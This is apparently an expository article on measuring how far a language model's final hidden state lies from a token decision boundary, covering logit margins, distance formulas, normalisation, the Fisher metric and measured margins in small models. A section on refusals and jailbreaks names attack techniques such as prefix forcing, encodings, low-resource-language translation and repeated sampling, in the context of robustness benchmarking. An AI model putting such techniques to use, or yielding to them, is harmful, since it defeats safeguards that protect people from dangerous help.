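# Distance to decision boundaries as a robustness measure for language model outputs

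## How a language model picks a token and what can flip it

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and in the simplest mode of use it writes the token with the highest score. Its lead over the second-highest can be large or almost zero. The distance to the decision boundary measures how far the vector used to compute the scores would have to move before a different token scored highest. Researchers first used such distances to describe how easily a small change to a picture could mislead an image classifier. For language models, the hope is similarly that an output far from the boundary will stay the same despite a rewording, numerical noise or an attack, while an output close to it may change.

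### From a prompt to a token

Suppose a model receives the question "Is chess a sport?" and an instruction to answer Yes or No. The model reads this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, often with the preceding space attached. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how the model processes them. It looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, using only the vectors at that position and those to its left. The vector computed at a position is called its hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state alone, which is the vector at the last position of the prompt after the last layer and a normalisation step that rescales it to a standard size.

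*Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (Brett, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model with 32 layers, hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Anything the layers compute about chess must fit into those 2,560 numbers to affect the answer.

The unembedding, a matrix with one vector per token, turns the final hidden state into scores. The score of token $t$ is the dot product $z_t = w_t \cdot h$: multiply the token's vector $w_t$ and the hidden state $h$ entry by entry, and add up the results. (Some models also add a constant for each token.) These scores are the logits. Say that Yes has a logit of 14.2 and No has 13.1, both invented figures, with every other token far behind. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

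$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all of them cancels out. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 1.1 makes Yes about three times as likely as No ($e^{1.1} \approx 3$), so the probabilities are 75% and 25%.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so in principle the answer is Yes every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so No comes out one time in four, or one time in five at a temperature of 0.8. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) point out in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* that even greedy decoding may give different outputs for the same prompt, because the number of other prompts that the hardware processes in the same batch can change which token has the highest logit.

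The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the whole procedure to get the next one, so a single token can affect the output well beyond its own position. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote a first answer into two copies of a conversation as though the model had given it, Yes in one and No in the other, so that the copies differed in exactly one token. Armstrong then asked a different question about the same thing in both copies ("Is chess mainly a hobby?"). The earlier answer changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the 22 models, and by 0.71 in the remaining one, which was very small. An earlier Yes made a later Yes more likely for all pairs of questions in one model, but for only 12% of them in another.

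Many changes to a text have no lasting effect. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing a single prompt word inside Qwen-3.5-4B substantively changed the reasoning in 29.4% of responses to school mathematics problems and changed the final answer in 23.0%. The word stayed suppressed for the entire response, so these shares probably overstate the effect of flipping a single token.

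### Boundaries, margins and flips

Picking one token is a classification problem in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a classifier's decision boundary as the set of inputs for which at least two classes tie for the highest probability. They extend the definition to whole responses by treating each possible sequence of tokens as a class, and calculate about $10^{169{,}790}$ decision regions for a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters. A single step has at most one region per token, so its geometry is much easier to study.

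In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) describes each token's region as the set of hidden states for which no other token has a higher logit. The region's boundary consists of the states where the token ties with another for the highest logit. For models that use the same token vectors for input and output, Mabrok also equates a token's region with the points closest to its vector. That is right only if all the token vectors have the same length. A longer vector tends to produce a larger dot product, so its token's region can include points that are closer to another token's vector.

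The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 1.1 in the chess example. The boundary distance is the length of the smallest change to the final hidden state that gives another token the highest logit. It depends on the margin and on how far apart the competing tokens' vectors are.

A flip occurs when a disturbance changes the winning token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that this happens exactly when another token gains more on the winner than the gap between their logits. If a disturbance raises No by 0.6 and lowers Yes by 0.6, No gains 1.2 on Yes and overtakes it if the gap was smaller than that. Raising both by 5 leaves the gap unchanged. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to show that the greedy token cannot flip if the margin exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes.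 A smaller margin does not guarantee a flip, because the extreme changes may fall on tokens with logits too low to win.

A flipped token also doesn't always change the answer. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space are separate tokens, and Armstrong had to add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer before comparing them. A hidden state can lie on the boundary between two spellings of Yes and still be far from any boundary with No.

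### Where a disturbance can enter

The simplest case is a disturbance to the final hidden state. Only the unembedding, a linear step, comes between this vector and the logits, so anyone who knows the disturbance can calculate how it changes the difference between the Yes and No logits. But users cannot change this vector directly.

A disturbance can also enter at an earlier layer, for instance when a researcher adds a vector to a hidden state to steer the model. The remaining layers may then amplify the change or cancel it. In Armstrong's experiment, the effect depended on the layer. Armstrong took the conversation that contained the earlier No and, at one layer, shifted the hidden state of that answer to what it would have been for a Yes. In the Qwen models, shifting it at an early layer reproduced nearly the whole effect on the second answer. The effect began to fall steeply between 35%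 and 65% of the way through the layers, depending on the model, because information about the original answer had already reached later positions.

Users disturb a model through the text of the prompt: a typo, a paraphrase, an added sentence. These changes can't be arbitrarily small, because replacing a token replaces its whole input vector. Liu and Chu compared prompts that put the same question in different templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together over much of the network's depth. The two results are not fully comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to unit length but not the language models' hidden states, which often get longer with depth. Still, forcing the difference to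 zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity to the template, which is decent evidence that the growing distance contributes to that sensitivity.

If a reworded prompt moves the final hidden state by less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the token cannot flip. However, it is hard to know beforehand how far a rewording will move the hidden state.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of how a change in the text affects a model's answers. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven leading models about 760,000 times, with and without a scripted line of user pushback against the model's answer. The effect of pushback was several times larger near a model's decision boundary. However, where the total effect was largest, about half of it came from items on which the model had been certain, so a search confined to items near the boundary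 would have missed a large part of the effect.

### Random disturbances and worst-case ones

Size is only half of the description of a disturbance. Direction matters at least as much, and an adversary gets to choose it.

In the classic demonstration, from image recognition, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added heavy random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). People could hardly read the result, but a classifier still got 51% of the digits right. The researchers then searched for the most damaging changes, and distortions of about 0.06 were enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stresses that linear classifiers have the same weakness, and the last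 step of a language model is a linear classifier.

High dimension explains much of the gap. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise typically has to be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the boundary distance before it changes the label. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers, that is a factor of about 50. The guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows, because the random direction might lead toward any of the additional rivals. With 248,320 tokens and 95% confidence, the paper's formula guarantees a factor of only about eight. The paper also covers an intermediate case, where an adversary can choose any direction within a random subspace. If that subspace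 has 1% of the dimensions, a change of ten times the boundary distance is usually enough to change the label.

The boundary distance is a worst-case measure because it is the size of the smallest change to the hidden state that can flip the token. Rounding errors and typos are not chosen to push the hidden state toward the boundary, so it may withstand much larger errors of this kind than the distance suggests. An attacker can choose a prompt for that purpose, but one who can only write text cannot move the hidden state in any direction they like.

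Guarantees based on margins go back to the same work on images. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount how defences repeatedly looked effective until somebody tuned the attack better, which made proofs attractive. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee for individual inputs. They divided the winner's lead over each rival by the fastest rate at which that lead could shrink nearby. No change smaller than the smallest result can alter the decision, and for a linear classifier this limit is exact. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made the method practical for larger networks by using a single, cruder limit on the rate of change for the whole network (its Lipschitz constant) and a training procedure that enlarged the protected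 area around each picture. These results concern pixels, which can be changed by as little as one likes. They also guarantee only that a decision is stable, so if a model answers the chess question wrongly with a wide margin, small changes will not correct it, as Brau and colleagues note of classifiers in general.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Much of the interest in robustness comes from a different boundary, the one between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list common techniques, including adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" and rewriting the request in a machine encoding. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI,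 sets a minimal standard for safeguards against readily accessible jailbreaks in weapons development and offensive hacking, which several leading models still do not meet.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A human or automatic judge decides which answers count, and the choice of judge can affect the rate more than any other factor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while one that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was counted it as successful in 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were only translations of the request back into English.

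The same researchers gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, without altering the requests or the model. The stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. At a temperature of 1, a token that trails the top token by a margin of 4.6 still has about a 1% chance of being picked, and about a 60% chance of being picked at least once in 90 independent draws.

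The boundary between refusing and complying also separates whole responses, which may share their first token or diverge only after several sentences. A logit margin applies to one token at one step. It is easy to compute, and its meaning is clear for a disturbance at the final hidden state, but an attacker changes the prompt, at the other end of the network. A disturbance can enter at the prompt, an earlier layer or the final hidden state, and the question is for which of these the margin helps predict its effect.

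## Measuring the distance from a hidden state to the nearest token boundary

A linear step turns the final hidden state into logits, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate the exact distance from that state to the nearest token boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave the formula in work on image classifiers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies it to next-token choice as part of a method for detecting wrong answers.

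### The distance formula

Write the logit of token $i$ as $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the constant, or bias, that some models add. Token $i$ beats token $j$ when $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$, which means that

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h + b_i - b_j > 0.$$

The hidden states that satisfy this inequality fill one side of a hyperplane, a flat surface on which the two tokens tie. Token $i$ must score higher than every other token to rank first, so its region is the intersection of such half-spaces, one for each other token in the vocabulary. A half-space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and an intersection of convex sets is also convex. So if two hidden states both give Yes, every state on the line between them also gives Yes.

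Now suppose that token $i$ wins at $h$ and a disturbance adds a vector $\delta$ to $h$. The lead of $i$ over $j$ changes by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta$, and a tie requires this change to cancel the lead $z_i - z_j$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so a disturbance that cancels the lead must satisfy

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \, \|\delta\| \ge z_i - z_j.$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta$ points in the direction of $w_j - w_i$. The shortest change that produces a tie with $j$ therefore has length $(z_i - z_j)/\|w_i - w_j\|$, and the boundary distance is the smallest such length over all rivals:

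$$d(h) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

This minimum is exact. Any shorter change leaves $i$ with the highest logit, so it cannot flip the token. A change of exactly this length toward the nearest hyperplane makes another token's logit equal to that of $i$. No token has a higher logit at that point, because all the other hyperplanes are at least as far from $h$. Any further change in the same direction flips the token.

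A single calculation gives the distance from the final hidden state to the nearest token boundary, because the boundaries there are flat. The boundaries of a whole network curve, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to approximate the network as linear, take a step, and repeat. This procedure does not always find the smallest change that crosses a boundary.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states, no biases and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$.

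| Token | Vector | Logit | A's lead | Separation from A's vector | Distance from $h$ to a tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4.0 | | | |
| B | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.803 | 0.277 |
| C | (0.1, 3) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.551 | 0.225 |

B is the runner-up, so the logit margin is 0.5. But the nearest boundary is with C. C's vector is almost twice as far from A's as B's is, so moving the hidden state in the right direction closes its logit gap with A almost twice as fast. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is about (−0.12, 0.19), which leaves A and C tied at 3.76 and B at 3.66. A program that checked only the runner-up would overstate the boundary distance by 23%.

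The margin still gives upper and lower bounds on the boundary distance. The distance is at most the margin divided by the separation between the winner's and runner-up's vectors, and at least the margin divided by the largest separation between the winner's vector and any other token's. In the example, these bounds are 0.277 and 0.141. If all token vectors were equally far apart, margin and distance would rank hidden states identically. The more the separations vary, the more the two rankings can differ.

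Checking many rivals adds little to the time needed to run the model. Liu and colleagues calculated distances for the 1,000 highest-scoring rivals at every step in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the time per token rose from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds. A search that checks rivals in descending order of logit can also stop early. Once a rival's logit gap, divided by the winner's largest separation from any token, exceeds the smallest distance found so far, no later rival can be closer.

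For a particular rival C, the formula generally gives only a lower bound on the distance to the region where C wins, as Liu and colleagues prove. To make C win, a change must put its score above those of A, B and every other token in the vocabulary, but the distance to the tie between C and A accounts only for A. For the nearest rival, the bound equals the true distance.

For other rivals, this lower bound can be far below the true distance, as it is for B. Moving $h$ by 0.277 to the nearest tie between A and B gives both a logit of 3.69, but C's logit there is 3.88. B does not have the highest logit anywhere near $h$. Its region is a thin wedge on the far side of the origin, containing states such as (−1, −0.63), where all three logits are negative and B's is the least negative. The nearest point of that wedge to $h$ is its tip at the origin, 2.24 away, which is eight times the lower bound.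 Finding the true distance to a named token requires minimising the length of the change under all the inequalities at once, which is much slower. The same problem arises when testing whether a small change could turn a Yes into a No, since a third token may overtake Yes before No does.

### Tokens that can never win

Some tokens may have no region at all. If we add a fourth token D to the example, with a vector that is the average of the other three, about (1.03, 1.5), then D's logit is always the average of the other three logits. It can tie the largest of them but never exceed it. Yet the formula gives a distance of only 0.243 from $h$ to the tie between D and A, which is closer than the tie with B.

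No hidden state can give the highest score to a token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, if the model has no biases. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable. With biases, the positions of the vectors are not enough to identify these tokens, so they test whether any hidden state satisfies all of a token's inequalities. Their fast search starts at the token's own vector. While another token scores highest, the search reflects the state across the hyperplane between the two tokens and tries again. If it fails after 2,500 attempts, they use an exact method for systems of linear inequalities to determine whether such a state exists.

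The researchers found no empty regions in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but did find some in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from one family with biases and 512-dimensional hidden states, and most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. The language models tested are small and old by current standards. Wider hidden states should make empty regions rarer. For 10,000 randomly chosen token vectors, the researchers expect none beyond about 30 dimensions. But trained vectors are not random, so empty regions can still occur above that width, as they did at 512 dimensions.

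A model with a narrow hidden state can still have a non-empty region for every token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that a narrow hidden state restricts which probability distributions a model can produce but, in theory, not which token can be the most likely. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove a more general result for ideally placed token vectors. If the hidden state has at least $2k$ numbers, the model can represent an even split among any $k$ tokens, which means the regions of those tokens meet somewhere. For $k = 1$, two numbers are enough, because token vectors spaced around a circle are all corners of their hull. Hidden states of 2,560 numbers would allow even splits among any 1,280 tokens. Whether a real model has empty regions therefore depends on where training has placed its token vectors.

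The distance to the nearest boundary is correct even if some tokens have empty regions, because the rival token wins just beyond the nearest hyperplane and therefore has a region. But when the formula is used to measure the distance to a particular token whose region is empty, it gives a finite distance to a region that does not exist.

### When the regions are nearest-neighbour cells

Papers often describe token regions as Voronoi cells, meaning that each region contains the hidden states closest to its token's vector. Without biases, this is right only if all token vectors have the same length, as expanding the squared distance shows:

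$$\|h - w_i\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\, w_i \cdot h + \|w_i\|^2.$$

The $\|h\|^2$ term in the squared distance is the same for every token, so the nearest token vector is the one with the highest value of $w_i \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2$. In a model without biases, the winning token is the one with the highest value of $w_i \cdot h$. The two rules agree everywhere only if all token vectors have the same length. Normalising the hidden state does not change this, because it leaves the token vectors' lengths as they are. Biases could compensate for unequal lengths if each equalled $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2$, up to a shared constant. Otherwise the regions form a power diagram, a generalisation of Voronoi cells in which each point has a weight.

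In the three-token example, the vectors for A, B and C have lengths of 2, 1.8 and 3. If the hidden state equals B's vector, (1, 1.5), the nearest token vector is B's, at a distance of zero. But the logits are 2 for A, 3.25 for B and 4.6 for C, so the top-scoring token is C.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* states the equal-length condition in a derivation but omits it from the definition of a token's region. The paper's "Voronoi margin" is a difference between logits, not a distance. Liang and colleagues give the correct hyperplanes, including biases, but call the regions Voronoi cells without mentioning the condition. The Voronoi label doesn't affect calculations that use the logits, but it leads to errors if someone treats the nearest token vector as the prediction, or the midpoint between two token vectors as a point on the boundary.

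### Length, angle and the final normalisation

In a model without biases, doubling $h$ doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. Each token region is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains a hidden state, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that state. Along this ray, the distance to the nearest boundary grows in proportion to the length of $h$. Doubling the hidden state in the example to (4, 2) gives logits of 8, 7 and 6.4 and increases the distance from 0.225 to 0.45.

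Dividing the boundary distance by the length of $h$ removes this effect. The result is the sine of the angle between $h$ and the nearest hyperplane. In the example, the sine is $0.225/2.236 \approx 0.10$, so the angle is 5.8 degrees. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported distances relative to the length of the image vector, with an average of 0.19% for GoogLeNet, then a large image classifier. Liu and colleagues divide by the distance from $h$ to a reference point where the logits differ as little as possible. Their Llama model has no biases, so this point is the origin, and their score for a single rival token is again the sine of an angle. With biases, the regions are generally not cones, and some can be bounded, so the length of $h$ can affect which token has the highest logit.

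Nearly all current models have a final normalisation that largely removes the question of length. The common version, RMSNorm, takes the vector $x$ from the last layer and rescales it to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the gain:

$$h = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\, x}{\|x\|}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the rescaling puts every vector on a sphere and the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. They tested this on four families of open models, and each model's outputs lay so precisely on its own ellipsoid that they could identify the model from a single step.

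The final hidden state lies on a fixed surface for every prompt, but the shortest straight line to a token boundary usually leaves that surface. A path to the boundary along the surface is at least as long as this line, so the straight-line distance is a lower bound on how far a real hidden state has to move before the token changes.

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, simplify the geometry by moving the gain into the token vectors. With $\bar{w}_i = w_i \odot \gamma$, the logit becomes

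$$z_i = \sqrt{d}\; \bar{w}_i \cdot \frac{x}{\|x\|} + b_i.$$

Only the direction of $x$ now affects the choice of token, so the natural measure of distance is the smallest angle $x$ would have to turn to change that choice.

This also means that a disturbance before the normalisation has a different effect from an equally large one after it. Suppose that $x$ has length $r$ and a small disturbance adds $\delta$ to it. The part of $\delta$ along $x$ changes only the length, and the normalisation undoes that change. The direction changes by approximately $\delta_\perp / r$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$, so the same $\delta_\perp$ turns a vector twice as long about half as far. Guda reports in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that the lengths of hidden states inside the tested models varied very little, so most of the variation between them was in direction.

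Zhang and colleagues tested their geometry on multiple-choice questions in which sensor data contradicted a user's claim. Adding such context changed $x$ substantially, by roughly 35% to 64% of its length, but the approximation still held up well, with correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 between predicted and observed logit differences. The predictions used the measured change in $x$, so the result supports the approximation but does not show that the change can be predicted from the prompt.

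In the same experiments, the effect of moving a hidden state depended heavily on the direction. The researchers took 802 wrong answers and pushed the model's hidden state along the difference between the token vectors of the correct answer and the user's answer. This corrected 80.2% of them, while random pushes of the same length corrected none. When the context consisted of raw motion readings, only 3% to 8% of the sideways change, measured by length, lay in directions that affect the four answer logits, compared with 3% or 4% for a random direction. A prompt can therefore move the hidden state a long way and barely affect the choice between the answers.

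### Measuring change in the output distribution

Moving the gain into the token vectors leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the boundary distances because it removes the stretching of the axes. Multiplying the hidden states by any invertible matrix also leaves the outputs unchanged if the unembedding undoes its effect, but it changes the distances if the matrix stretches some directions rather than only rotating the space. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different boundary distances, which is a good reason not to compare raw distances across models.

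Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two hidden states should count as close if they produce similar probabilities for the next token. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's old and new probabilities, with each token weighted by its old probability. For a small change $\delta$ to the hidden state, it is approximately

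$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = W^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W.$$

$G$ is the Fisher metric, $W$ is the unembedding, with one row per token, $p$ is the list of current probabilities, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The proof in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* starts from the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ with respect to $h$. This gradient is $w_t - \bar{w}$, where $w_t$ is the token's vector and $\bar{w}$ is the average token vector weighted by the probabilities. Multiplying each difference by its transpose and averaging over the tokens with the same weights gives $G$. *FishBack* (2026) notes that $G$ is therefore the covariance of the token vectors under the current prediction.

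A disturbance $\delta$ changes each token's logit by $w_t \cdot \delta$, and $\delta^\top G\, \delta$ is the variance of these changes, weighted by the token probabilities. A large change to the logit of a token with negligible probability therefore adds almost nothing to the variance. Because the variance depends only on the probabilities and the logit changes, it stays the same however a model divides its gains between the normalisation and the unembedding.

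At a temperature of 1, tokens A, B and C in the three-token example have probabilities of 48.6%, 29.5% and 21.9%. The shortest change to the hidden state that reaches the boundary lowers A's logit by 0.24 and raises B's by 0.16 and C's by 0.56. Half the variance of these logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.051, close to the exact KL divergence of 0.053.

Park and colleagues also show that straight-line distance can fail to reflect changes in the probabilities of unrelated tokens. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from verb forms such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". Adding the steering vector directly is the shortest route by straight-line distance, but along that route the model gave substantial probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". A route chosen to keep the KL divergence small moved probability mainly from one verb form to the other.

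The Fisher metric does not measure how close a token is to flipping, however. If only two tokens have any appreciable probability, $p$ and $1 - p$, then

$$\delta^\top G\, \delta = p(1-p) \left((w_1 - w_2) \cdot \delta\right)^2.$$

By this measure, the same small push has about 25 times as much effect at 50% as at 99%. But the distribution changes smoothly across the boundary. When the winner's probability falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the distribution barely changes, yet the greedy token does. A fall from 99% to 60% changes the distribution much more but leaves the greedy token the same. This second change matters far more to a user who samples, because the other token now comes up in 40% of draws instead of 1%. Under greedy decoding, only the first change affects the text, and boundary distance is the measure that captures it.

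## How large the margins of real models are

On Wikipedia text, measured median logit margins range from about 0.5 to 1, and roughly one position in twenty has a margin below 0.05. These figures come from models with at most about four billion parameters. Margins appear to be much wider when models generate their own answers to questions than when they process text written by people.

### Why the share of small margins should grow in proportion

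*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* predicts that, for a small threshold $\varepsilon$, the share of hidden states with a margin below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

By the distance formula, the states near the boundary between tokens A and B with a margin below $\varepsilon$ form a layer that extends $\varepsilon / \|w_A - w_B\|$ on each side of that boundary. Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the layer's thickness and, as long as the layer is thin, its volume.

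Mabrok applies this to a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of hidden states. The hypothesis is that the hidden states a model really produces lie on such a surface, and that it has far fewer dimensions than the vectors have numbers. For the final layers of six models, one estimate gives 11 to 17 dimensions, in spaces of 768 to 2,048. The theorem is then

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = \frac{A}{\lambda V}\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

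where $\eta(\varepsilon)$ is the share of the surface with a margin below $\varepsilon$, $V$ is the surface's total volume and $A$ is the total area of the token boundaries on it. The surface must be smooth and of finite extent, and the boundaries must consist of smooth pieces with limited curvature. Near a boundary, the margin must also grow at a rate of at least $\lambda$ per unit of distance. This last condition excludes a surface that only grazes a boundary. There the margin could grow with the square of the distance, and the share would be proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead.

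These assumptions imply the proportionality but not the coefficient. The formula uses $\lambda$, which is only a lower limit on the rate of growth, as the rate everywhere. It also counts the layer on only one side of each boundary.

### Margins in six small models

Mabrok tested the prediction on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using about 1,800 hidden states per model. On a plot of the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, a proportional relationship gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes between 0.87 and 1.12 and matched the points closely ($R^2$ above 0.985). The table shows these results and Brett's for a larger model.

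| Model | Parameters | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Share below 0.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.041 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 51% | 1.12 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 0.050 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 47% | 0.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.048 | 0.51 | 1.65 | 49% | 1.03 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 0.047 | 0.56 | 1.71 | 45% | 1.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 0.055 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 40% | 0.87 |
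| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.047 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 43% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 4.2 billion | 0.065 | 1.03 | 6.15 | 30% | 0.91 |

Only about 90 of the 1,800 states lie below the 5th percentile, so the lower end of each line rests on few observations and small differences between slopes mean little. Mabrok nevertheless takes OPT-1.3B's lower slope as a sign that its vocabulary divides the space more efficiently than GPT-2's. This confuses the slope, which is an exponent, with the coefficient. Dividing 5% by the 5th percentile gives rough coefficients of 1.2 for GPT-2, 0.9 for OPT-1.3B and 0.8 for the Qwen model.

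The upper ends of the six small distributions are strangely low. If GPT-2's margin is below 1.48 at 95% of positions, its top token has a probability of at most 82% at those positions. Yet ordinary text contains many near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a long name. The correlation between margin and entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, is also surprisingly weak, at −0.16 to −0.23, compared with −0.65 in Brett's data. An error in calculating the logits could explain both, though there is no direct evidence of one, so I would be wary of the absolute sizes of these margins.

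### A larger model and a precision artefact

Brett repeated the measurement on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with far more data, using 256,577 positions from the same collection. The number format made the first results fit the straight line worse than those of any small model, with an $R^2$ of 0.927.

The model computes its logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, its values are spaced 0.0625 apart. The chess logits of 14.2 and 13.1 would round to 14.1875 and 13.125, shrinking the margin from 1.1 to 1.0625. Because the margins are differences between logits rounded in this way, the 256,577 margins took only 223 distinct values.

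To remove the artefact, Brett converted the final hidden states to 32-bit numbers and multiplied them by the unembedding again at that precision. The margins then took 238,399 distinct values, $R^2$ rose to 0.9997, and the coefficient of the linear law rose from 0.655 to 0.762. The new margins still contain slight rounding errors because the hidden states came from a 16-bit calculation. They also differ from the margins in normal use, where the model picks the top token from the rounded logits.

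The same artefact appears in other studies as exact ties, which should almost never occur between unrounded logits. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), the smallest margin in the output was exactly zero for 38% of test items, because the software returned log-probabilities in bfloat16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared the outputs of a small chat model in two 16-bit formats. The outputs diverged on 59 of 100 prompts, and for 30 of those 59 the margin at the point of divergence was exactly zero. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) found over 16,384 positions that rounding flips concentrate at small margins, so the grid loses detail in the range where it would be most useful.

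With the artefact removed, the median margin is 1.03, which makes the top token 2.8 times as likely as the runner-up. At the 5th percentile, the margin is 0.065, and the top token is only 7% more likely. The linear law is accurate here, predicting that 0.762 times 0.065, or almost exactly 5%, of margins fall below this value. For margins below 0.5, it predicts 38%, while the true share is 30%. Brett attributes the slope of 0.91 to a positive second-order term, but such a term would push the slope above 1. Brett also says that all six of Mabrok's models showed the same effect, but three of the six slopes are above 1.

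Margins also tend to be larger where the text is more predictable. The top token matched the article's next token 21.6% of the time when the margin was below 0.5, 46.6% when it was between 1 and 2, and 99.3% when it was above 5. Many small margins thus occur where several continuations are plausible, and even an ideal model would have small margins at some of these positions. Brett then widened the margins by further training.

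### Reading earlier layers through the final unembedding

Brett also multiplied hidden states from earlier layers by the final unembedding, as though the model had stopped there, and calculated the margins of the resulting logits. From layer 4 to layer 20 these margins are close to zero and unrelated to how well the model eventually predicts the next token.

To measure that relation, Brett used a penalty that is high where the margin is small, and correlated its ranking with that of the final loss, which is high where the model gives the actual next token a low probability. At layers 31 and 32, the last two, the correlation is 0.84. This is mostly to be expected, because a model cannot give a token 95% probability without a wide margin. At layers 24 to 28 the correlation changes sign, to −0.29. Positions with narrow margins there tend to be those that the model goes on to predict well. (The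 margins themselves cannot change sign, since the highest logit is never below the second-highest.)

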